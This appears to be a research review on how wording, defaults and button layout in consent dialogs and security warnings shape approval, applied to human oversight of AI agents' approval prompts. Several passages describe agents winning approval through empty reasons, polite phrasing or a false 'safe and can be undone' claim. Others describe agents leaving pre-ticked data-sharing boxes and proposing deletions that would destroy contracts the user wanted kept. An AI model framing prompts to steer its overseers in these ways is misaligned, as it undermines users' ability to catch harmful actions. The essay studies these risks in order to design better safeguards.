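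The reported odds ratio for this difference is 0.71. The odds of approval are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. The plainest rationale had odds of 1.76, an approval rate of 64%. Multiplying by 0.71 gives odds of 1.25, or 56%, so one polite phrase lowered approval by about eight percentage points for a typical participant. "Please allow" had no clear effect.

Neither study shows whether politeness improves people's judgment or only makes them refuse more, because neither included requests that people should have refused. Böhme and Köpsell's results give some reason for optimism, since an approver who stops to think might notice a problem. But the effect might fade once every dialog is polite.

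### Does the reason matter?

Agents often give a reason for what they propose, and so do apps. On iPhones, a developer can add a sentence of explanation to the system's permission dialog. In *The effect of developer-specified explanations for permission requests on smartphone user behavior*, Tan, Nguyen and colleagues (2014) tested these explanations soon after Apple introduced them, with 772 smartphone users and requests for six kinds of resource. According to Xu's course slides on the study, *Ubiquitous and Mobile Computing CS 528*, the main result was that 568 participants approved 74% of requests with an explanation and 66% of those without one.

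Tan and colleagues also invented an app called Party Planner and gave it explanations from a pool of 14. People rated some explanations better than others, but approval rates didn't differ significantly between them. Approval seemed to depend on whether a reason was given, regardless of what it said.

In a 1978 study by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When the researcher had only a few pages to copy, the empty reason "because I have to make copies" worked nearly as well as a real one. For a longer job, only a real reason helped. If approvers behave the same way, they will consider an agent's reasons only when the request already seems like a lot to ask, and a one-line command that deletes a folder may not.

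*Explanation Beats Context* (Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues, 2021) also found that giving reasons increased approval. In the experiment, 473 people used mock-ups of 30 apps and answered about 1,800 requests in total. Reasons increased approval more when the request appeared as the app opened than when it appeared as the app needed the resource, presumably because people in the middle of a task can often guess the purpose. Agents mostly ask in the middle of a task, so stated reasons may have less effect on approval of their requests.

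The largest and most recent of these experiments found that the stated reason had no detectable effect on whether people allowed access to their location, or on whether they shared their exact or approximate location. Berke and Johnson (2026), in *Approximate vs Precise*, showed 2,579 American Android users location requests from three imaginary apps. Some requests gave no reason. Others gave an informative reason, the empty phrase "Your location is needed for app functionality", or a reason that mentioned advertising. Only 32% of participants could afterwards identify the last reason they had seen.

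To test whether reasons affected the people who had read them, Berke and Johnson repeated the analysis with the 829 participants who answered correctly. They still found no effect. This check is limited because it used only the ride-share app, and just 2.4% of all participants refused that app's request, which left little room for reasons to make a difference.

What did change people's answers was the type of app:

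| App | Does it need a location? | Participants who refused |
|---|---|---|
| Wallpaper | No | 42.9% |
| Local news | Approximate is enough | 16.9% |
| Ride share | Exact location helps | 2.4% |

If one treats the wallpaper app's request as the one to refuse and the ride-share app's as the one to allow, the catch rate is about 43% and the false refusal rate about 2%, so more than half of participants shared their location with the wallpaper app. This measure credits everyone who refused the wallpaper app with catching a bad request, though some may refuse everything they don't need. People could tell the requests apart fairly well by comparing what the app wanted with what it was for. Among those who allowed access, 91% gave the ride-share app their exact location, while 71% gave the news app only an approximate one.

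It isn't clear why Tan and colleagues found an effect and Berke and Johnson didn't. Explanations were new in 2014, and people may since have learned to ignore them. The two studies also used different apps, and a reason can help more when the app itself doesn't make the purpose of a request clear. Either way, there is little evidence that people weigh what a reason says, and an agent that writes "to complete the clean-up you requested" may gain approvals without giving the approver anything to check.

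In the 2025 experiment by Elbitar and colleagues, people who read a specific reason, such as "to scan your documents", felt better informed than those who read "to work correctly", but weren't significantly more likely to approve. Even "For more information, see the privacy policy on our website", which gave no information about the request, made people feel slightly better informed. A company that tests its prompts by asking users whether they felt informed would therefore learn little about whether they noticed the contracts.

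The same experiment compared two goal frames, one stating the benefit of granting a permission and the other the drawback of withholding it. Approval rates were almost identical. People were a little more satisfied with their decision after reading about the drawback, perhaps because "Without this permission, you cannot scan your documents" is more direct.

### Assurances and comparisons

Ending a rationale with "We do not collect or transfer any personal data outside your phone" multiplied the odds of approval by 1.43, the largest effect of any addition that Elbitar and colleagues tried in 2025. That was enough to raise approval with the plainest rationale from 64% to about 72%. A reminder that people could change permissions later raised it to about 69%. Participants had no evidence that the promise about data was true. The researchers advise developers to include it only if it is true,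 and acknowledge that a malicious developer could use the same sentence.

Promises don't always reassure people. According to the American Marketing Association's *The Bulletproof Glass Effect* (2023), Brough, Norton and colleagues found that prominent, detailed privacy notices could make consumers feel more vulnerable and less willing to buy, much as bulletproof glass in a house can make visitors wonder about the neighbourhood. Permission requests may differ because the person receiving one is already thinking about their data, whereas a shopper isn't until they see the notice.

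An agent that adds "This is safe and can be undone" to an approval prompt could gain approvals both by promising safety and by telling the user that the action is reversible. For `rm -r /shared/archive` with no backup, the sentence would be false. Harnesses could block such a claim unless software has confirmed that a backup exists.

People also judge a risk against whatever came before it. In *Uninformed Consent*, a thesis based partly on experiments he published with colleagues in 2013, Adjerid (2018) found that simple notices of weaker privacy protection could make people disclose less, as policymakers hope. But in one experiment the notices' effect depended on whether protection seemed to be rising or falling, even though the actual risk was constant. In another, a simple misdirection that left the risk unchanged cancelled the notice's effect.

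Adjerid, Peer and Acquisti's *The paradox of wanting privacy but behaving as if it didn't matter* (2018) reports experiments in which everyone completed two surveys. In the first, some people had strong protection, meaning their answers would be encrypted, unlinked to their email address and not shared, while others had weak protection. In the second, everyone had the same intermediate protection, which was a step down for the first group and a step up for the second. This apparent change affected what people actually disclosed more than people expected when they only imagined the situation. Those who imagined it also overestimated how much the real level of protection would affect them.

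An agent can create the same contrast without anyone intending it. Suppose it first proposes to delete everything on the shared drive and the user refuses. It then proposes to delete only the archive folder. The new proposal is much smaller and seems to respond to the refusal, but it would still destroy 37 contracts. A prompt that describes it as "narrower than the previous request" would be accurate, but the user needs to compare it with the original instruction.

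### "99.1% match" and "37 contracts"

A harness could describe the deletion in either of these ways:

- "99.1% of these files match your rule"
- "37 of these files are contracts you asked to keep"

Most people would probably refuse more often after reading the second sentence, but framing would be only part of the cause. The sentences differ in what they emphasise (the matching files or the exceptions) and in how they give the number (a percentage or a count). The second also adds the fact that the exceptions are contracts. A reader of the first can't tell whether they are contracts or, for example, files that the user forgot about.

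An experiment that compared only these two sentences couldn't tell which difference had worked. One could separate emphasis from omission with four versions that all use counts:

| | Contracts not mentioned | Contracts mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on matches | "4,175 of 4,212 files match your rule" | "4,175 of 4,212 files match your rule; the others are contracts you asked to keep" |
| Emphasis on exceptions | "37 of 4,212 files don't match your rule" | "37 of 4,212 files are contracts you asked to keep" |

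Comparing the rows would measure the effect of framing, and comparing the columns would measure the effect of the missing fact. The missing fact will probably matter more, because framing effects tend to be modest when the facts are complete, while the drug facts box changed many people's choices by giving them figures they had lacked. The experiment would also need the harmless version of the folder. In that version the count falls from 37 to zero, which is easy to notice, but the percentage only rises from 99.1% to 100%.

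Applying these findings to agent approval prompts is extrapolation, because the people in these experiments were choosing treatments, answering surveys or responding to phone and consent dialogs, and none of them was supervising an agent. The phone studies are the closest, since participants had to allow or deny a request by software, so their findings on politeness, promises and reasons are the most likely to carry over. But those participants were mostly imagining the situation, and the risk was to their privacy rather than their files. The medical findings involve a different kind of decision, which people would normally take days over and discuss with a doctor. The advice to use counts rests partly on that medical evidence and partly on arithmetic, which holds for any reader.

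### Whether any wording is neutral

"Delete 4,212 files" and "Free up 18 GB" could both be true descriptions of the same command. Even a designer who doesn't want to influence anyone has to choose one. Leaving out the description doesn't help, because people tend to judge by whatever they can see. Plain, standard wording also influences people. In Böhme and Köpsell's experiment, the familiar-looking dialog was the one people accepted without much thought.

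Merely mentioning a subject can change behaviour. In a survey experiment reported in *Now that you mention it*, Marreiros, Tonin and colleagues (2017) drew people's attention to either the positive or the negative sides of companies' privacy policies. In both cases, people became more cautious about disclosing information. Many seem not to have been thinking about privacy until the researchers raised it.

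A more workable standard would be what people would decide if they had all the facts and time to consider them. Researchers could let some participants inspect the folder, then see which prompt leads other participants to the same decisions. By this standard, a good prompt doesn't have to be neutral in tone. If people who inspect the folder nearly always refuse to delete it, a prompt that leads most people to refuse works well, provided it doesn't also discourage them from deleting a harmless folder.

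Some designers may prefer to recommend a choice openly, as some security warnings do. One argument for this is that wrongly approving an action and wrongly rejecting one do unequal harm. But if all prompts share a template, a frightening tone would also appear on harmless proposals.

Another precaution is to fix the wording before anyone knows what the action will be. If every deletion prompt states how many files fall outside the user's request, neither the agent nor the developer can switch to "99.1% match" when the exceptions look bad. The template will still emphasise some facts over others, but it will do so in the same way for harmful and harmless proposals. This works only if the harness can count the exceptions correctly. If the agent decides that "your rule" means "files older than two years", old contracts match the rule and the count of exceptions is zero.

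Medicine's usual remedy is to show both frames. International standards for patient decision aids recommend giving the chance of survival together with the chance of death. McNeil and colleagues suggested that knowing about the framing effect might itself help doctors and patients resist it. The research on mismatched descriptions supports showing both frames, since the effect can disappear when the options include the same kinds of information. Levin, Gaeth and colleagues (2002) also gave both frames to each of 102 people, but they did so a week apart to measure how much each person's answers changed, so they did not test showing the frames side by side.

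Giving both frames in an approval prompt is useful only if each contains the fact that matters. "99.1% of these files match your rule and 0.9% don't" is balanced, but it takes longer to read than a single frame and omits the contracts. "Deletes 4,175 old files and 37 contracts you asked to keep" gives the benefit and the harm in eleven words. For the harmless folder, the same template would read "Deletes 4,175 old files and no contracts", and the user would have good reason to allow it.

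## Order, defaults and buttons

People would probably answer an approval prompt differently if its layout changed, even if the wording stayed the same. For example, the sentence "Deletes 4,175 old files and 37 contracts you asked to keep" could appear above two equal buttons, Allow and Refuse. A designer could also make Allow bright blue, move Refuse into a menu, or put the whole sentence behind a link called "Details".

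Much of the evidence on layout comes from cookie banners, where websites ask permission to store small tracking files in a visitor's browser. European law requires this consent, and many websites make it easier to give than to withhold. Researchers call such manipulative designs dark patterns. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined the banners on 680 popular British websites. Only 12.6% made refusing everything as easy as accepting everything, and 56.2% ticked optional boxes in advance.

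### Where the banner appears

*(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) reports three experiments with 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website. In the first, visitors saw the same consent banner, with equal buttons for accepting and declining, in one of six positions. When the banner was a box at the bottom left, 37.1% of visitors responded, compared with 9.6% for a bar along the bottom and 2.9% for a bar along the top. The box probably covered text that people wanted to read, while the top bar mostly covered the site's logo. More people accepted than declined in every position, so position mainly affected whether people responded at all.

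Nouwens and colleagues found something similar when they compared a consent notice in a strip across the page with one in a box that blocked the page until the visitor answered. People who answered were equally likely to consent with either design, but visitors ignored the strip 3.6 times as often as the box. An approval prompt usually holds up the agent until somebody responds, so its place on the screen probably matters less than how the buttons and facts inside it are arranged.

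### Ticked boxes and closed windows

A default is what happens if a person changes nothing. In their second experiment, Utz and colleagues showed some visitors a list of cookie categories or companies with a box beside each. When the boxes were already ticked, about 30% of visitors on phones and 10% on computers accepted everything. When the boxes started empty, fewer than 0.1% did.

Most visitors ignored the banner, so counting all visitors understates the default's effect. Among those who accepted or refused every category, 84% of 1,380 accepted when the boxes began ticked, and only two of 1,239 did when they began empty. Records of about three million decisions from Cookiebot, which supplies banners to other websites, showed a similar difference, with 99% accepting when the boxes began ticked and 6% when they began empty. Those websites chose their own defaults, however, so their visitors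 may have differed in other ways.

Machuletz and Böhme (2020), in *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, tested a related design on 150 university students in two countries. Students who saw a highlighted button that selected every purpose at once agreed to more purposes than the control group and were worse at remembering what they had chosen. They also regretted the choice more often when the researchers reminded them of it.

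Defaults also have strong effects in other settings. Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) combined 58 experiments on subjects such as retirement saving and organ donation and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, about twice the average framing effect in Kühberger's meta-analysis. The effects varied widely, and a few defaults had no effect or backfired.

Closing a window also triggers a default, and people often don't know which one. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, gave 563 Americans a browser extension that showed one of six cookie banners when they visited a new website and passed their choices on to the site where it could. The participants visited 20 assigned sites and then browsed as usual for a week. In that week, they closed the plainest banner without choosing 22% of the time. Closing a banner accepts cookies on most American websites, but when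 asked what closing it meant, 52.2% said it refused cookies and 21.7% said it accepted them.

Farronato and colleagues estimate that, if websites must show banners, people are best off when closing one means accepting, because that is what most of them want. A designer shouldn't copy this rule for approval prompts. Most agent proposals are harmless too, but the two mistakes differ greatly in cost. Suppose that 5% of the proposals a user leaves unanswered are harmful:

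- average cost of allowing by default = 0.05 × harm from a bad action
- average cost of refusing by default = 0.95 × cost of a needless delay

Refusing is the better default if the average harm is more than 19 times as bad as the delay. If a needless refusal wastes one minute of the user's time, the average harm only has to be worse than losing 19 minutes, and losing 37 contracts is much worse than that.

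### Refusal on a second screen

Nouwens and colleagues had 40 people in the United States install a browser extension that added consent banners to the websites they visited. Removing the "reject all" button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Most participants were young and had degrees, and many came through a computer science mailing list, so they probably understood such banners better than most people.

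Two larger experiments confirm the direction of the effect. In the American field study, removing the refuse button cut refusals from 24% to about 6% on the assigned websites, and from 14% to about 5% during ordinary browsing. Acceptance rose by only eight and five percentage points respectively, because some people closed the banner or accepted just a few categories. *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions* (Bielova, Litvine and colleagues, 2024) tested 3,947 people in France and found that the share who refused or customised fell from 17% to 4%.

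In *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2021) found that designs favouring consent had no clear effect among 228 British users, but about 94% of participants consented, which left little room for an increase. A second experiment reversed the designs to favour refusal, and consent was 53.2%. Participants in both experiments reported more control over their data when one of the options was harder to reach, so feeling in control, like feeling informed, is a poor test of a design.

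People miss information behind a second click as often as they miss buttons there. In the experiment by Nouwens and colleagues, people opened "more options" in 6.9% of cases, and when a list needed scrolling, they didn't scroll 68.6% of the time. If approvers opened "Details" as rarely, about 93 in 100 would decide on the shared drive without seeing the 37 contracts. Approvers probably look more closely at deletions than at cookie notices, but for many of them, putting a fact behind a link still has the same effect as omitting it.

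### Bright buttons

Making one button stand out has a less consistent effect than moving the other button away. Bielova and colleagues sent each participant to three invented online shops to look up product details. Each participant saw one of six banners on the first two sites, and everyone saw the version with equal buttons on the third.

| Banner on the first two sites | Refused or customised, first site | Refused or customised, third site |
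|---|---|---|
| Equal buttons | 17% | 19% |
| Refuse only on a second screen | 4% | 10% |
| Accept highlighted | 18% | No clear difference |
| Refuse highlighted | 34% | 30% |
| Traffic-light colours and icons | 38% | 27% |
| Buttons that mention tracking | 47% | 36% |

Only the last banner changed the wording of the buttons; the others changed the layout, colours or icons. Highlighting Accept made no difference, perhaps because people already pressed it out of habit. Half of those who accepted gave habit as a reason.

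In the French study, highlighting Refuse doubled refusals from 17% to 34%. Graßl and colleagues had found no such effect with 255 people, nor had Berens and colleagues with about 100 people per banner. The larger French sample doesn't fully explain the disagreement, since a rise that big would usually show up with 100 people in each group. Designers shouldn't count on a doubling until someone repeats the result.

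Farronato and colleagues found that placing "accept all" first raised acceptance by 3.8 percentage points during ordinary browsing, and greying out the alternatives added less than two points. *Designing Consent* (Lin, 2026), a revised version of the study, adds a survey in which a separate American sample and a European one had similar attitudes to privacy and banner design. This similarity makes it more likely that the findings apply beyond the original participants, although the survey didn't test how the new groups would respond to different layouts.

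Equal buttons don't guarantee that people choose what they want. In the French survey, 31% said they weren't comfortable sharing data in any way. Bielova and colleagues estimate that between 31% and 48% would refuse or customise if their choices matched their preferences, but 17% did so with equal buttons. The banners that favoured refusal came closer to that range, though people may overstate their concern for privacy in a survey.

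### Effort, implied advice or inattention

There are three plausible reasons why layout changes answers. Refusing may take more effort, people may read a highlighted or preselected option as a recommendation, or they may press a button before they have taken in the alternatives. Each problem needs a different remedy. Requiring the same number of clicks to approve and refuse would fix the first but do little about the other two.

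Effort explains the second-screen results well. Farronato and colleagues found that opening the settings menu added about four seconds to a decision that otherwise took around seven. When they hid the accept button, which most people wanted to use, acceptance during ordinary browsing fell from 61% to about 18%. Refusals rose by about nine percentage points, while the share who closed the banner rose by 30. If people had read the layout as advice, most of those put off should have pressed "reject all". Inattention could also be part of this effect, because some people may not have realised that they could still accept through the settings.

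Highlighting Refuse worked in France even though both buttons took one click, so effort can't explain the effect. *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (Johnson and Goldstein, 2003) asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. When donation was the default, 82% agreed, compared with 42% when the default was not to donate and 79% when people had to choose without a default. Changing the answer took one click, so effort can't explain much of this difference either. People may have taken the default as advice or been reluctant to depart from what seemed to be the existing arrangement.

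Bielova and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar highlight on Refuse might also have made people reconsider. The timings give this little support, since people spent an average of 4.2 seconds on that banner and 4.1 seconds on the one with equal buttons. The traffic-light banner and the one that mentioned tracking took 5.7 seconds, so extra thought is a better explanation for those two.

There is some evidence that people weren't paying attention. Students who saw the highlighted button in Machuletz and Böhme's study were worse at recalling their choice, but they should have remembered it if they had knowingly followed a recommendation. The American field study also suggests inattention, since the order of the buttons had a clear effect on acceptance only during ordinary browsing, when people were probably thinking about something else.

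On the third site in the French experiment, everyone saw equal buttons, but people who had previously seen Refuse highlighted were still more likely to refuse. They may have formed a habit within two banners, and they may also have learned that refusing was harmless. When Utz and colleagues asked visitors what would happen if they declined, 45 of 94 expected to lose access to the site or some of its functions. A person who declines once and still gets in has less reason to accept next time. The third banner came only minutes after the first, so the study can't show how long the effect lasts.

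Researchers could test why approvers choose a highlighted button by making each option take the same number of clicks and telling some approvers that the software picks the highlighted button at random. If approvers treat highlighting as advice, it should influence this group less. Asking approvers immediately afterwards what they had allowed would show how many understood it.

### Overseeing an agent on manipulative pages

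An agent that uses websites for a user encounters dark patterns, and the user may be expected to catch the ones it misses. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 websites with one manipulative design each, such as a pre-ticked box for data sharing or an extra item in the shopping basket. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, doing the other eight. They could pause a recording, let it run to signal approval, or skip the task to signal disagreement.

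On average, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when overseeing the agent. Tang and colleagues write that oversight helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show an improvement in 10, no change in four and a decline in two. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person could change a result by about nine percentage points.

The agent deserves some of the credit. In an earlier test without human overseers, Operator had avoided 11 of the manipulations by itself and stopped to ask the user about the other five. If the recordings resembled that test, human judgment mattered most in these five:

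| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing |
|---|---|---|
| Preselected settings | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Forced disclosure of personal data | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |

The average for these five rose from 33% to 54%, so people still fell for nearly half of the manipulations. Many of the successes came from people stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. Every page in this experiment had something wrong with it, so the results can't show how often the same caution would stop harmless tasks.

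Oversight also narrowed people's attention. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they oversaw, compared with 59% of those they did themselves. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked, and one said of the rest, "I did not even see other ones." Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and 13 had to guess why it had made a choice. People almost always checked when the agent explicitly asked for confirmation. An approval prompt can therefore get their attention, but they may look only at what the agent shows them.

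Agents can also carry a website's defaults into the user's decision. When Tang and colleagues tested agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, both noticed a ticked box for sharing information and left it ticked because the task didn't require them to change it. These are old models, and newer ones may be more careful. Still, a prompt such as "Submit this order?" could lead a user to approve data sharing that neither they nor the agent had actively chosen. The harness could prevent this by listing in the prompt any optional boxes the website had already ticked.

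### Buttons on an approval prompt

None of these experiments varied the layout of an agent's approval prompt, so their findings apply only partly to such prompts. Most websites still open if a visitor refuses cookies, but refusing an agent's request stops a task that the user wants done. Users therefore have a reason to press Allow even when the buttons are equally prominent, and a highlighted Refuse button may have less effect than it did in France.

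The effort of refusing probably carries over best, and it may be greater for agents. Allowing the agent to delete the archive takes one button press, but a user who refuses has to explain what it should do instead. Designers could reduce that difference by adding a third button, "Delete the other 4,175 and keep the contracts", which would also provide the third answer that some of Magentic-UI's testers wanted.

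Cookie studies also have no equivalent of a harmful proposal. They measure how many people consent, and whether that is the right answer depends on each person's preferences. A layout that raises refusals might raise the false refusal rate as much as the catch rate. In an invented example, approvers with equal buttons catch 60% of harmful proposals and wrongly refuse 5% of harmless ones. A highlighted Refuse button then makes a fifth of those who would have pressed Allow press Refuse, whatever the proposal:

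- catch rate = 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 68%
- false refusal rate = 5% + 0.2 × 95% = 24%

If 10 of 200 proposals were harmful, the button would lead people to stop about one more harmful action and 36 more harmless ones. The gap between the rates at which they stop harmful and harmless actions would shrink from 55 to 44 percentage points, so they would be worse at telling the two apart. Moving the number of contracts from "Details" to the first screen is more likely to help them do so.

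A harness could also highlight the Refuse button only when a check finds a conflict with the user's request. Users could then read the highlight as a warning, but plain buttons would falsely reassure them whenever the check missed a conflict.

Allow shouldn't be the preselected answer for a deletion, since someone who is typing when the prompt appears could approve it by pressing Enter. In *Okay whatever*, Habib, Li and colleagues (2022) compared 12 cookie banners in a study of 1,109 people, and the design that best met the researchers' aims included a permanent button for changing the decision later. A similar button could let people revoke permissions granted with "Yes, and don't ask again", and those that Claude Cowork users were unable to revoke inside the app.

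## Warnings that are noticed and warnings that are understood

Browser warnings are closer to approval prompts than cookie banners are, because they interrupt a task to warn people of a possible danger. Phishing warnings appear when a site seems to be a fake that collects passwords, and malware warnings appear when a site may infect the computer. Certificate warnings, which researchers often call SSL warnings, appear when the browser can't confirm that it has a private connection to the right site. Researchers have measured how often people turn back at these warnings, but fewer studies have measured whether people understand them. Many people turn back without knowing why, and some go ahead even though they understand the warning.

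### Warnings that stop people

Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You’ve Been Warned*, invited 60 people in Pittsburgh to what looked like a study of online shopping. The participants used their own credit cards to buy paper clips on Amazon and a cheap item on eBay. After each purchase, the researchers sent an email that seemed to come from the shop and linked to a fake login page. What happened next depended on the participant's browser:

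| Warning | Participants | Entered details on a fake page |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 2: a box over a dimmed page, with a choice to leave or continue | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer 7: a full page with the same choice | 20 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer 7: a small pop-up with no choice | 10 | 9 |
| None (older browsers) | 10 | 9 |

The small pop-up was no better than no warning. It could take five seconds to appear, and anyone already typing dismissed it by accident, so six of the ten people missed it at least once.

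Both of the other warnings blocked the page, but Firefox's worked much better. Half of the people who saw Internet Explorer's full-page warning thought they had seen it before, probably because the browser used a similar design for certificate errors, which many had learned to ignore. Ten of the 19 people who saw it knew that it concerned fraudulent sites, compared with 17 of 20 for Firefox. The participants kept their usual browsers, so the groups may also have differed in other ways. One person who went ahead reasoned that "it couldn't be that bad", since the browser offered the option of continuing. An Allow button may reassure some approvers in the same way.

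Some people stayed safe without understanding the warning. Two closed it unread, clicked the link in the email again, and repeated this four or five times before deciding that the site was broken. Egelman and colleagues call this failing safely. An approval prompt can also fail safely if closing it counts as a refusal, but someone who refuses without knowing the reason may well approve the same action when the agent proposes it again. Of the people who obeyed the phishing warnings, 32% still thought the emails were genuine and so believed that their orders would be cancelled.

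The warnings also led some people to check for themselves. Eleven Firefox users looked again at the email or the site's address. Four Internet Explorer users checked too, but the check reassured them that the fake site was real. One of them didn't know what a genuine Amazon address looks like and took "amazonaccounts" for one, so checking didn't help.

### Bank sites and library sites

Every login page in that experiment was fake, so it could measure only the catch rate. Certificate warnings are a harder test, because they often have harmless causes, such as a mistake by the site's owner. Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (*Crying Wolf*, 2009) showed certificate warnings to 100 people who had to look up information on their bank's website and a university library's.

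Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, summarise the results for existing browsers. With Firefox 2, 90% of people clicked through the warning at the bank and 95% at the library. With Firefox 3, which had a more elaborate warning that took several clicks to dismiss, the figures fell to 55% and 60%. With Internet Explorer 7, they were 90% and 100%.

People ought to be warier at the bank's website than at the library's, since they have more to lose there and banks seldom misconfigure their websites. With Firefox 2, 10% of people obeyed the warning at the bank and 5% did at the library. With Firefox 3, 45% and 40% did. If people should obey the bank's warning and ignore the library's, the newer warning increased correct and mistaken refusals equally, by 35 percentage points. It made people more reluctant at both sites and apparently no better at telling when to worry, although the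 groups were small.

Sunshine and colleagues also tested two warnings of their own. These did better than the existing ones, but many people still went ahead. The researchers suggested that browsers block dangerous connections outright and stop showing warnings in harmless cases.

### Twenty-five million warnings

People may take more risks in a laboratory because they assume the researchers will protect them. When another team repeated the certificate experiment, more than 40% of participants admitted the setting had influenced them. Akhawe and Felt avoided this problem by using data from Firefox and Chrome users who had agreed to share it. They recorded what happened after 25.4 million real warnings in May and June 2013.

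Firefox users clicked through 7.2% of malware warnings and 9.1% of phishing warnings. Chrome users clicked through 23.2% and 18.0%. Nearly all of these warnings were correct, so the catch rates were between about 77% and 93%, far higher than the earlier experiments had suggested. The warnings had also improved since those experiments, in some cases because of them.

Users ignored certificate warnings more often, clicking through 33.0% of them in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome. Part of the difference arises because Firefox could remember a decision to trust a site, whereas Chrome showed the warning at every visit. Someone who turns back from one site and visits another nine times despite its warning would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also blocked users from continuing when certain important sites, such as PayPal, had certificate errors, which removed from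 the count some of the warnings that people would have been most likely to obey. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this blocking explains at most 15 of the 37 percentage points.

Some evidence suggests that people used the details when they could see them. Chrome named the error in the main warning, and its users clicked through 81.8% of warnings about an unknown issuer but only 57.4% of those about an expired certificate. Firefox named the error in the last of several dialogs, where people continued between 80% and 88% of the time whatever the error was. However, anyone who reached that dialog had already decided twice to go ahead, so the small differences there may only mean that the information came too late.

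Expertise gave little protection. Linux users and people who tested early versions of the browsers, who are probably more technical than average, often clicked through more warnings than other people. *Bridging the Gap in Computer Security Warnings*, by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, observes that experts sometimes understand a warning and dismiss it as unimportant. Six of the less expert people interviewed had a more dangerous misconception, that they could safely ignore certificate warnings on a bank's website because banks have good security.

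### More people turned back, but few understood why

Google's Chrome team wanted fewer users to click through its SSL warnings. *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (Almuhimedi, 2014) describes a test of six alternative designs over 130,754 warnings, which varied the images, the style and the number of steps needed to continue. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) reports on a full redesign meant to improve both comprehension (users know what the danger is) and adherence (users turn back). The team cared more about comprehension and treated adherence as the fallback.

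The old warning said that the site's certificate came from "an entity that is not trusted by your computer's operating system". The new one was titled "Your connection is not private" and warned that attackers might steal passwords, messages and credit cards. A standard formula put the old text at an eleventh-grade reading level and the new text between the sixth and seventh grades.

To test comprehension, the researchers collected 7,537 answers to short online surveys, each with one question about a mock warning. One question was whether ignoring the error while checking email might give the computer malware or let a hacker read the email. The second answer is correct, and 37.7% of people chose it after reading the old text, compared with 49.2% after the new text. Guessing would have given 50%. Asked which data would be at risk on Facebook, about three-quarters of people chose "All of the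 above", which included documents on their own computer.

To test adherence, the team showed different warnings to people using early versions of Chrome in June and July 2014, with more than 4,000 warnings of each kind. People turned back 30.9% of the time with the old text and layout, 32.1% with the new text in the old layout, and 58.3% with the new text in a new layout. In the new layout, the button for leaving the site was bright blue, while the link for continuing was grey and appeared only after a click on "Advanced". After Google released the new warning to everyone, adherence rose from 37% to 62%, and was still 61% several months later.

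So the layout accounted for nearly all of the change in adherence. But adherence has the same weakness as an overall approval rate. Felt and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't tell which warnings came from real attacks. *Improving SSL warnings*, Felt's talk about this work, lists harmless causes, including a computer with the wrong time, a Wi-Fi login page and software installed by a school or employer. Suppose one in 100 certificate warnings signalled a real attack, and the new layout put people off equally in every case. Then for each person it protected, it would have needlessly turned away 99 others.

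That may be an acceptable drawback in a browser. Most people in the Chrome data saw at most one certificate warning a month, and they could usually visit another site. Someone supervising an agent may answer dozens of prompts a day, so mistaken refusals would soon add up.

Felt and colleagues blame conflicting advice for how little such careful rewriting achieved. Experts on warnings recommend text that is short, simple and free of jargon, but also specific about the danger, and it takes many words to explain who can intercept an encrypted connection and what they could read. The researchers suggest that a warning might work better if it displayed the user's own Facebook login details, but they didn't test this. Approval prompts have an advantage because people usually don't have to learn anything to understand them, so a detail such as "37 contracts" can be short, simple and specific.

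Browsers have changed a lot since these studies, so the old click-through rates don't describe how people behave today. Full-page warnings replaced the kind of small pop-up that failed in 2008. By 2013 about a fifth of Chrome's certificate warnings offered no way to continue, much as Sunshine and colleagues had recommended. Mozilla's *Designing Better Security Warnings* describes a later Firefox warning, with the heading "Warning: Potential Security Risk Ahead" and a section called "What can you do about it?". Mozilla adopted the same two goals of comprehension and adherence. In 2023 Chrome replaced the padlock beside web addresses because many people thought it meant the site was trustworthy, when it only meant the connection was encrypted.

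### Making people look at the publisher's name

A warning can also direct attention to the one fact the decision depends on. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) paid people to review three online games. The third game's website, which the researchers secretly ran, seemed to need a Microsoft browser plug-in, and participants saw an imitation Windows dialog for approving the installation. The dialog listed the publisher as "Microsoft Corporation" for some people and as "Miicr0s0ft Corporation", with an extra "i" and two zeros, for others.

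The researchers designed several ways of making people look at the publisher's name before they could press the install button:

- A yellow highlight moved from the words "this publisher" on the button to the name itself.
- The name appeared letter by letter over four seconds.
- The user had to move the mouse across the name.
- The user had to type the name.
- A second pop-up asked the user to look at the name.

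People could close the dialog or decline at any time, so only the risky choice took longer. The best designs reduced the share of people who chose the less safe option by up to half. In a second experiment, the decisive field listed the permissions a game requested, either to store a cookie or to access every file on the computer. The effects were similar in size, but the experiment had fewer participants and the evidence is weaker.

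A third experiment tested people after they had answered the same dialog many times, which usually makes them stop reading it. A field that had been irrelevant then contained an instruction they needed. People whose dialogs forced them to look at the field were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as those in the control group.

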